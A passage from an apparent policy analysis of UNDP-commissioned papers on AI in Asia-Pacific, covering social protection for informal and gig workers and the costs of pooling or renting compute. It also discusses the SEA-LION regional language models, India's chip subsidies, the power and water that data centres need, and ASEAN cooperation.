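The background paper on the wider economy, by Shahid Yusuf of George Washington University's Growth Dialogue, doesn't provide one either. Yusuf recommends seven measures to speed up AI adoption, including training in digital skills, tax and financing schemes for AI providers, and better protection of privacy and consumers. None is about social protection, perhaps because he expects AI to have little effect on income distribution in the region until well into the 2030s. He does think countries that depend on cheap labour could eventually fall behind.

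Sarayu Natarajan and colleagues at the Aapti Institute wrote a paper on online gig workers, the freelancers who find jobs such as design, translation or coding through websites like Upwork. They want India and Indonesia to recognise these workers as a distinct category in labour law, count them in labour surveys, create social protection schemes that include health insurance, and subsidise retraining for people whose work AI takes over. They also want governments to publish standard contracts that set out payment terms and how to settle disputes.

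The evidence that AI is already taking this work is thin. In job postings from before and after the release of generative AI tools, demand seemed to fall more for tasks that AI does well than for tasks it does less well, but the result was not statistically significant. Even if the tools had no effect, a difference that large would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. Some of the few workers interviewed did report less demand for simple tasks. All the interviewees had taught themselves to use AI and were aged between 20 and 30, so the interviews provide little evidence about older freelancers.

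These workers would need better protection even without AI, because they typically have no unemployment insurance, health benefits or pension, and they often work under vague contracts. India has begun to extend social protection to gig workers such as delivery riders, but it has done almost nothing for those who work online.

At the launch, Aneja went further than the report's tables, asking for better data on the labour market, new strategies for creating jobs, a different approach to training, and wider social protection. She also said that many entry-level jobs, through which people learn a profession, "are going away", and that governments have to rethink apprenticeships. Better data should probably come first, since a government that doesn't know which entry-level jobs are disappearing can't tell which apprenticeships to offer.

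### Why insurance and retraining miss most workers

Natarajan and colleagues put informal employment at 88% of jobs in India in 2024 and 59.4% in Indonesia in early 2025. UNU-WIDER's *Towards peace decent work and greater equality* puts India's figure as high as 90%. Informal workers usually have no proper contract and no employer who pays into a fund for them.

Under unemployment insurance, the employer and the worker normally each pay a share of the monthly wage into a fund, and the worker can claim from it when the job ends. A street vendor has no employer to contribute. A freelance translator whose orders fall from ten a month to four has lost most of her income, but she has no dismissal letter to show and is not officially unemployed. AI could leave more people without this insurance, because formal workers who lose their jobs may end up in informal ones.

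Retraining is currently the more popular idea. UN DESA's latest World Social Report, *The New Economics of Social Inclusion* (2026), recommends investment in education, job creation and skills, and fairer labour market and tax policies. According to Global Issues' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026), the report urges governments to keep retraining workers whose jobs AI may change or replace, and not to rely only on creating new jobs.

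A person who lives on each day's earnings can't easily stop work for a three-month course, even a free one. Programmes that recruit through employers or require school certificates will also miss many informal workers. Indonesia's Kartu Prakerja avoids part of the problem by accepting young people without formal education, and it offers courses in AI and data science. Natarajan and colleagues present it as a model but give no figures on whether its graduates earn more.

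Tax-funded cash transfers suit informal workers better, because recipients don't have to prove that they had a job or lost it. But transfers require a list of recipients, which again risks leaving people out. A country that expands them therefore needs the complaints desk and human checks even if it uses no AI.

### What it would cost

Most people in the poorest countries have no social protection to reinforce. The ILO estimated in 2024 that only about one in ten people in low-income countries received any social protection benefit, compared with just over half of people worldwide. In the 20 countries most vulnerable to climate change, more than 90% of people have no social protection, according to UN DESA's *UNDP’s Vision for Social Development*.

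The ILO also estimated that low-income countries would have to spend an extra 52% of their GDP every year to give everyone a basic package of essential health care and cash benefits for children, new mothers, disabled people, the unemployed and the old. If a typical low-income government collects about 13% of GDP in taxes, this extra spending would be about four times its tax revenue.

Middle-income countries are in a much better position. The gap for low- and middle-income countries together is only 3.3% of GDP, because the larger economies dominate the total. India and Indonesia could plausibly close much of their gaps over several years through taxes and growth, if their governments chose to.

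A low-income country would have to start with something far smaller. A benefit worth a tenth of average income per person, paid to a tenth of the population, costs 1% of GDP, or about a thirteenth of the tax revenue in the example. Even this would be difficult for many governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned when the World Social Report came out that nearly half of the world's poorest countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it. Interest payments are also taking their largest share of revenue in a generation.

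A government that can afford only a small transfer could pay it to young children or old people, because age is easier to check than income or employment. The money would reach many informal households, including some that lose work to AI, but it would replace only a small part of a call-centre salary.

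## Can countries get compute and models by pooling their resources?

A government that can barely afford a small cash transfer will not build its own AI data centres, but UNDP suggests that it share them with its neighbours. Its 2026 article proposes that countries treat compute, data and foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) as regional public goods, so that they depend less on a few large technology companies. Its two examples are an ASEAN-wide cloud for AI research and a South Asian project to build models for local languages.

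### How sharing would work

Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity, good data and scarce specialists. Few countries have all of these, and a small one would not use the chips all year. Suppose five countries each need 1,000 AI chips for ten weeks a year. If each bought its own, they would have 5,000 chips that sat idle most of the time. If they took turns, 1,000 would be enough. Leaving AI equipment idle is especially wasteful because the equipment ages fast. In UNDP's background volume, Yusuf notes that a data centre can become obsolete in seven years.

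Commercial cloud companies already offer much of this saving by renting out chips by the hour, so a country that needs ten weeks of computing can pay for only ten weeks. A public regional cloud would have to offer something more, such as a lower price, reserved time for researchers from poorer members, or stricter rules on who can see the data.

Joint buying could achieve some of this without a new building. A global supplier has little reason to rewrite a contract for Bhutan, but it might do so for several South Asian governments that buy together. They could ask for a discount, notice of price rises, better support for Nepali or Sinhala, and the right to move their data elsewhere. The governments would have to keep negotiating as a group, though, and a supplier could tempt one away with free credits.

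The right to move data matters because vendor lock-in builds up slowly, as a ministry stores records in one supplier's format, writes software around that supplier's system and trains staff to use it. Muthukrishna and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who wrote chapter 5 of the background volume, recommend common data formats and rules that let users export their data. For lower-capacity countries, Schellekens recommends regional standards for the same purpose. This is sensible because a global supplier wouldn't follow a standard set by one small country.

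Open models, which anyone can download and run, also make it easier to leave a supplier. On its web page for the report, UNDP calls for regional and global cooperation on open models.

### What SEA-LION has achieved

The best test of the language-model idea is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of open models from AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced the models in *SEA-LION*.

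The developers take an open model that a large company has already trained and continue the training with text from the region. The latest version starts from two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The developers added text in languages such as Burmese, Indonesian and Vietnamese, some of it paired with English translations. They also included mathematics, science and code so that the models would keep their existing skills. In a second stage, a stronger "teacher" model scored the new models' answers piece by piece and indicated what it would have produced instead.

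On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, the larger model scored 63.44, up from 49.30 for the Nvidia model it was built on. The smaller model's score rose from 46.06 to 51.57. These gains show that the adaptation worked, but not how close SEA-LION comes to the best commercial models in Thai or Burmese.

The first stage of training used 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 114 hours for the smaller model and 187 hours for the larger, or roughly 9,600 chip-hours in total. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $24,000. The full cost was certainly higher, because this figure excludes the second stage, failed attempts, data collection and salaries. Even so, the price of chips is unlikely to stop a middle-income country from adapting a model.

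Language coverage is a harder problem. A model processes text in fragments called tokens, and the smaller Nvidia model splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous system did. It therefore learns less from each page of training text. A service that charges by the token would charge a Cambodian user about five times as much for the same sentence. The first stage of training included no dedicated Filipino material, so any improvement in Filipino at that stage had to come from what the models learned in other languages.

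*OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building Southeast Asian models cheaply, describes two versions of the project's earlier, fourth generation. The one built on Google's Gemma used about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, including Khmer and Lao. The one built on Alibaba's Qwen used about 100 billion tokens in seven languages, excluding both.

Ho (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* that SEA-LION had also used Meta's Llama, which it replaced with Qwen. So a project based on open models can avoid being tied to one supplier. But each new base model needs fresh training, and the move to Nvidia's models made Khmer harder to process.

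SEA-LION is only partly a regional public good. Anyone can use it, but Singapore runs and pays for it, and Cambodia has no vote on whether the next version handles Khmer properly. Companies fill some of the gaps where they have customers. The Indonesian technology group GoTo, for example, has released a free model that covers Bahasa Indonesia and four regional languages (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). Lao has far fewer speakers and is much less attractive to companies, so shared public money would probably do more good there.

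A South Asian project could use the same method. Several of the region's languages are spoken in more than one country, such as Bengali (India and Bangladesh) and Tamil (India and Sri Lanka), so one collection of text and speech could serve two countries.

### India's subsidised chips

India subsidises compute on its own. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the rent for startups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the usual world price at $2.50 to $3 an hour.

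The scheme has helped to produce Indian models. The government allotted 4,096 chips for six months to Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru. In February 2026, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. The allotment is about 18 million chip-hours, nearly 1,900 times what SEA-LION used in its first stage. Countries that only want a model to work in their own languages therefore have good reason to adapt an existing one.

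A smaller country that wanted 1,000 chips around the clock for a year would have to pay for 8.76 million chip-hours. The last column of the table compares the cost with an invented digital budget of $20 million:

| Price | Per chip-hour | 1,000 chips for a year | Share of a $20 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's subsidised rate | $0.75 | $6.6 million | 33% |
| The same chips without a 40% subsidy | $1.25 | $11 million | 55% |
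| Market rate | $2.50 | $21.9 million | 110% |

A country that copied India's scheme would have to pay about $4.4 million in subsidy itself in this example. It also might not get the price India got before the subsidy, because Indian suppliers were bidding for a very large order and some of the chips on offer are weaker than those the market rate is based on.

The background papers suggest a cheaper regional version. In chapter 3, Hu Xian and Fang Chen of Tsinghua University estimate that a regional hub for open AI tools might need about $50 million over five years. If the hub spent all of that renting chips at the market rate, it could get about 450 of them and would have no money left for staff. That would be plenty of chips for adapting models or forecasting floods, but far too few to train a rival to the leading models.

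### Own, rent or download?

The main argument for owning compute, alone or with neighbours, is that a country relying on foreign systems may be unable to negotiate their price or keep them running in a political dispute. Aneja and colleagues report that India, Indonesia and Thailand are building domestic clouds, but think that many governments probably cannot afford to, and that even those that can might have better uses for the money. They favour smaller models for specific tasks, trained on carefully chosen data.

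Yusuf likewise thinks most countries can adapt small open models, and the World Bank wants the least-ready countries to mostly rent.

Downloadable models have made this advice easier to follow. Many of the best are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed models. That delay hardly matters to a ministry that wants to answer farmers' questions or translate a health leaflet. Hosted services are also cheap at the moment, and customers don't pay for idle chips.

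Today's below-cost prices may not last, but that is a better argument for using open models than for owning chips. If one host raises its price, a ministry can move an open model to another, whereas a government that has bought a data centre must keep paying for power, repairs and replacements. Owning chips becomes cheaper than renting them only when they are in use most of the time, and few low-income countries have that much work for them.

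Foreign companies neglect small languages, but that doesn't settle the argument for ownership either. A country that buys chips still needs people to collect and check text in a language such as Khmer. Once they have, a developer can train on rented machines, as the small number of chip-hours used for SEA-LION suggests. Schellekens recommends regional cooperation for hard levers and learning from others on soft ones. Judging by SEA-LION, sharing language data and specialists may be more useful than sharing chips.

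For security, where a model runs matters more than which country it comes from. A ministry that uses a chatbot hosted in China or the United States sends its citizens' questions there. If it runs a downloaded copy on a machine in its own country, the questions can stay there, whoever trained the model. The copy may still contain the developer's political bias or hidden flaws, and finding these takes expertise that a small government probably lacks. Neighbouring countries could share a testing team. Aneja and colleagues make a related proposal for regional sandboxes that smaller governments could use.

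Liang and colleagues warn that centralised storage of public data raises the risk of unauthorised access. If several countries kept their health records in a shared cloud, a single break-in could expose them all.

Export rules weaken the argument that owning chips makes a country independent. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs or technology, so a government that buys its own still needs permission from the US government. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. A new administration dropped it in May, before most of it took effect. Under such a rule, a country could keep using the chips it already owned but might not be able to replace them. Customers of foreign cloud providers would also suffer if those providers couldn't expand.

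A supplier can withdraw access, as Microsoft did in July 2025 when it suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A hospital that lost its triage software for a few days could be in serious trouble.

A government can protect itself against being cut off by a supplier without owning a large data centre. It can keep a downloaded model and a copy of its data, arrange a second supplier, and buy a few servers for services that must never stop. For most low-income countries, this is better value than a national or shared data centre. A middle-income country with steady demand, reliable power and records that it can't legally send abroad has a better case for owning more computing capacity.

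### Power and water

The host country has to supply a data centre with electricity and water, whoever owns it. Schellekens cites projections from the International Energy Agency that data centres will use twice as much water and nearly three times as much electricity by 2030. Malaysia, which wants to become a regional hub, already has trouble meeting the demand. In 2025 its water regulator said it had approved fewer than 18% of the water applications from 101 data centres in the south of the peninsula, because it was worried about the public supply.

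A data centre's environmental impact also depends on the grid. Hu and Fang report that in 2023 Google's data centres in Finland ran on up to 97% carbon-free energy, while comparable sites in parts of Asia ran on 4% to 18%. UNDP warns in its 2026 article that countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled grids could end up hosting "data farms" for the rest of the world while earning little from them.

UNDP wants governments to require data centres to use efficient designs and renewable power. Hu and Fang suggest that centres larger than 10 megawatts should get half their power from renewable sources by 2030, and that investment in centres that run on renewables should earn a 30% tax credit. To limit water use, they propose regional caps based on local supply and grants covering 20 to 30% of the cost of fitting better cooling.

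The 10-megawatt threshold would exempt small public projects. A cluster of 1,000 high-end chips needs roughly 1.5 megawatts, including cooling, so the quota would apply mainly to large commercial sites. But a data centre could meet the quota by buying renewable power that homes and factories already use, which would leave them with a larger share of the coal power. Microsoft's deal in Singapore is a better model. The company agreed to buy the output of new rooftop solar panels for 20 years, which helps pay for extra capacity. A poor country with few large customers may struggle to get such a deal.

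### Could a global fund pay?

In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI to help countries that can't afford compute, data or training. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion in February 2026. Split equally among 100 countries, that would give each a one-time payment of $30 million, enough to rent about 1,400 chips for a year at the market rate. The money would probably last longer if the fund spent most of it on language data, training and joint purchasing.

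A target doesn't oblige any donor to pay. The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel can assess evidence about who benefits from AI, but it has no money to give out.

### Who hosts, who pays and whose law applies?

ASEAN now has a legal basis for some regional cooperation. Its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023 (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). The legally binding agreement sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It enters into force in mid-May 2027, 180 days after the signing.

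The first projects that Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, mentioned after the signing were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, not shared computing. The agreement could still help with shared computing, because a regional cloud is of little use if members can't send data to it. Goh (2026) reported in *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* that Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, also plans to deepen arrangements for data flows and bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together.

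Countries that are ready can start a project under the agreement and let others join later. This prevents one slow member from blocking everyone, but Singapore and Malaysia could then design a shared service years before Lao PDR can use it. The founders could partly offset this by reserving computing time and governing board seats for later members.

Choosing a host would be awkward because the host gets investment, skilled jobs and control of the building in a dispute, but also has to find the power and water. Singapore has the specialists but very little land. Malaysia already has data centres, though its water regulator is worried about how much water they use.

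Deciding how to split the cost is no easier. If members paid equal shares, the poorest would subsidise neighbours who used the service more. If each paid for what it used, the richest would probably take most of the computing time. Contributions based on national income, with a guaranteed minimum of computing time for every member, would be fairer, but taxpayers in the richer countries would have to accept paying more.

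A shared cloud would also raise legal problems. If Indonesia stored patients' records in Malaysia, a Malaysian court might be able to order their release, and a patient in Jakarta might not know where to complain. The ASEAN agreement lets willing countries open data flows in particular sectors, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. A shared cloud would need more detailed rules and somebody to enforce them. Zhou and Zhu point out that ASEAN's existing digital plan has no dedicated regional authority to carry it out.

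Narrow projects have a better record. Since 2001, Cambodia, China, Lao PDR, Myanmar, Thailand and Viet Nam have shared data on infectious diseases through the Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network. Flood forecasts and collections of public text would be good first AI projects because they need little personal data and every member can use a copy without leaving less for the others.

South Asia has a more basic obstacle to pooling resources, because tension between India and Pakistan has stalled its main regional body for years. But India and Bangladesh could build a shared collection of Bengali text and speech if just the two of them agreed.
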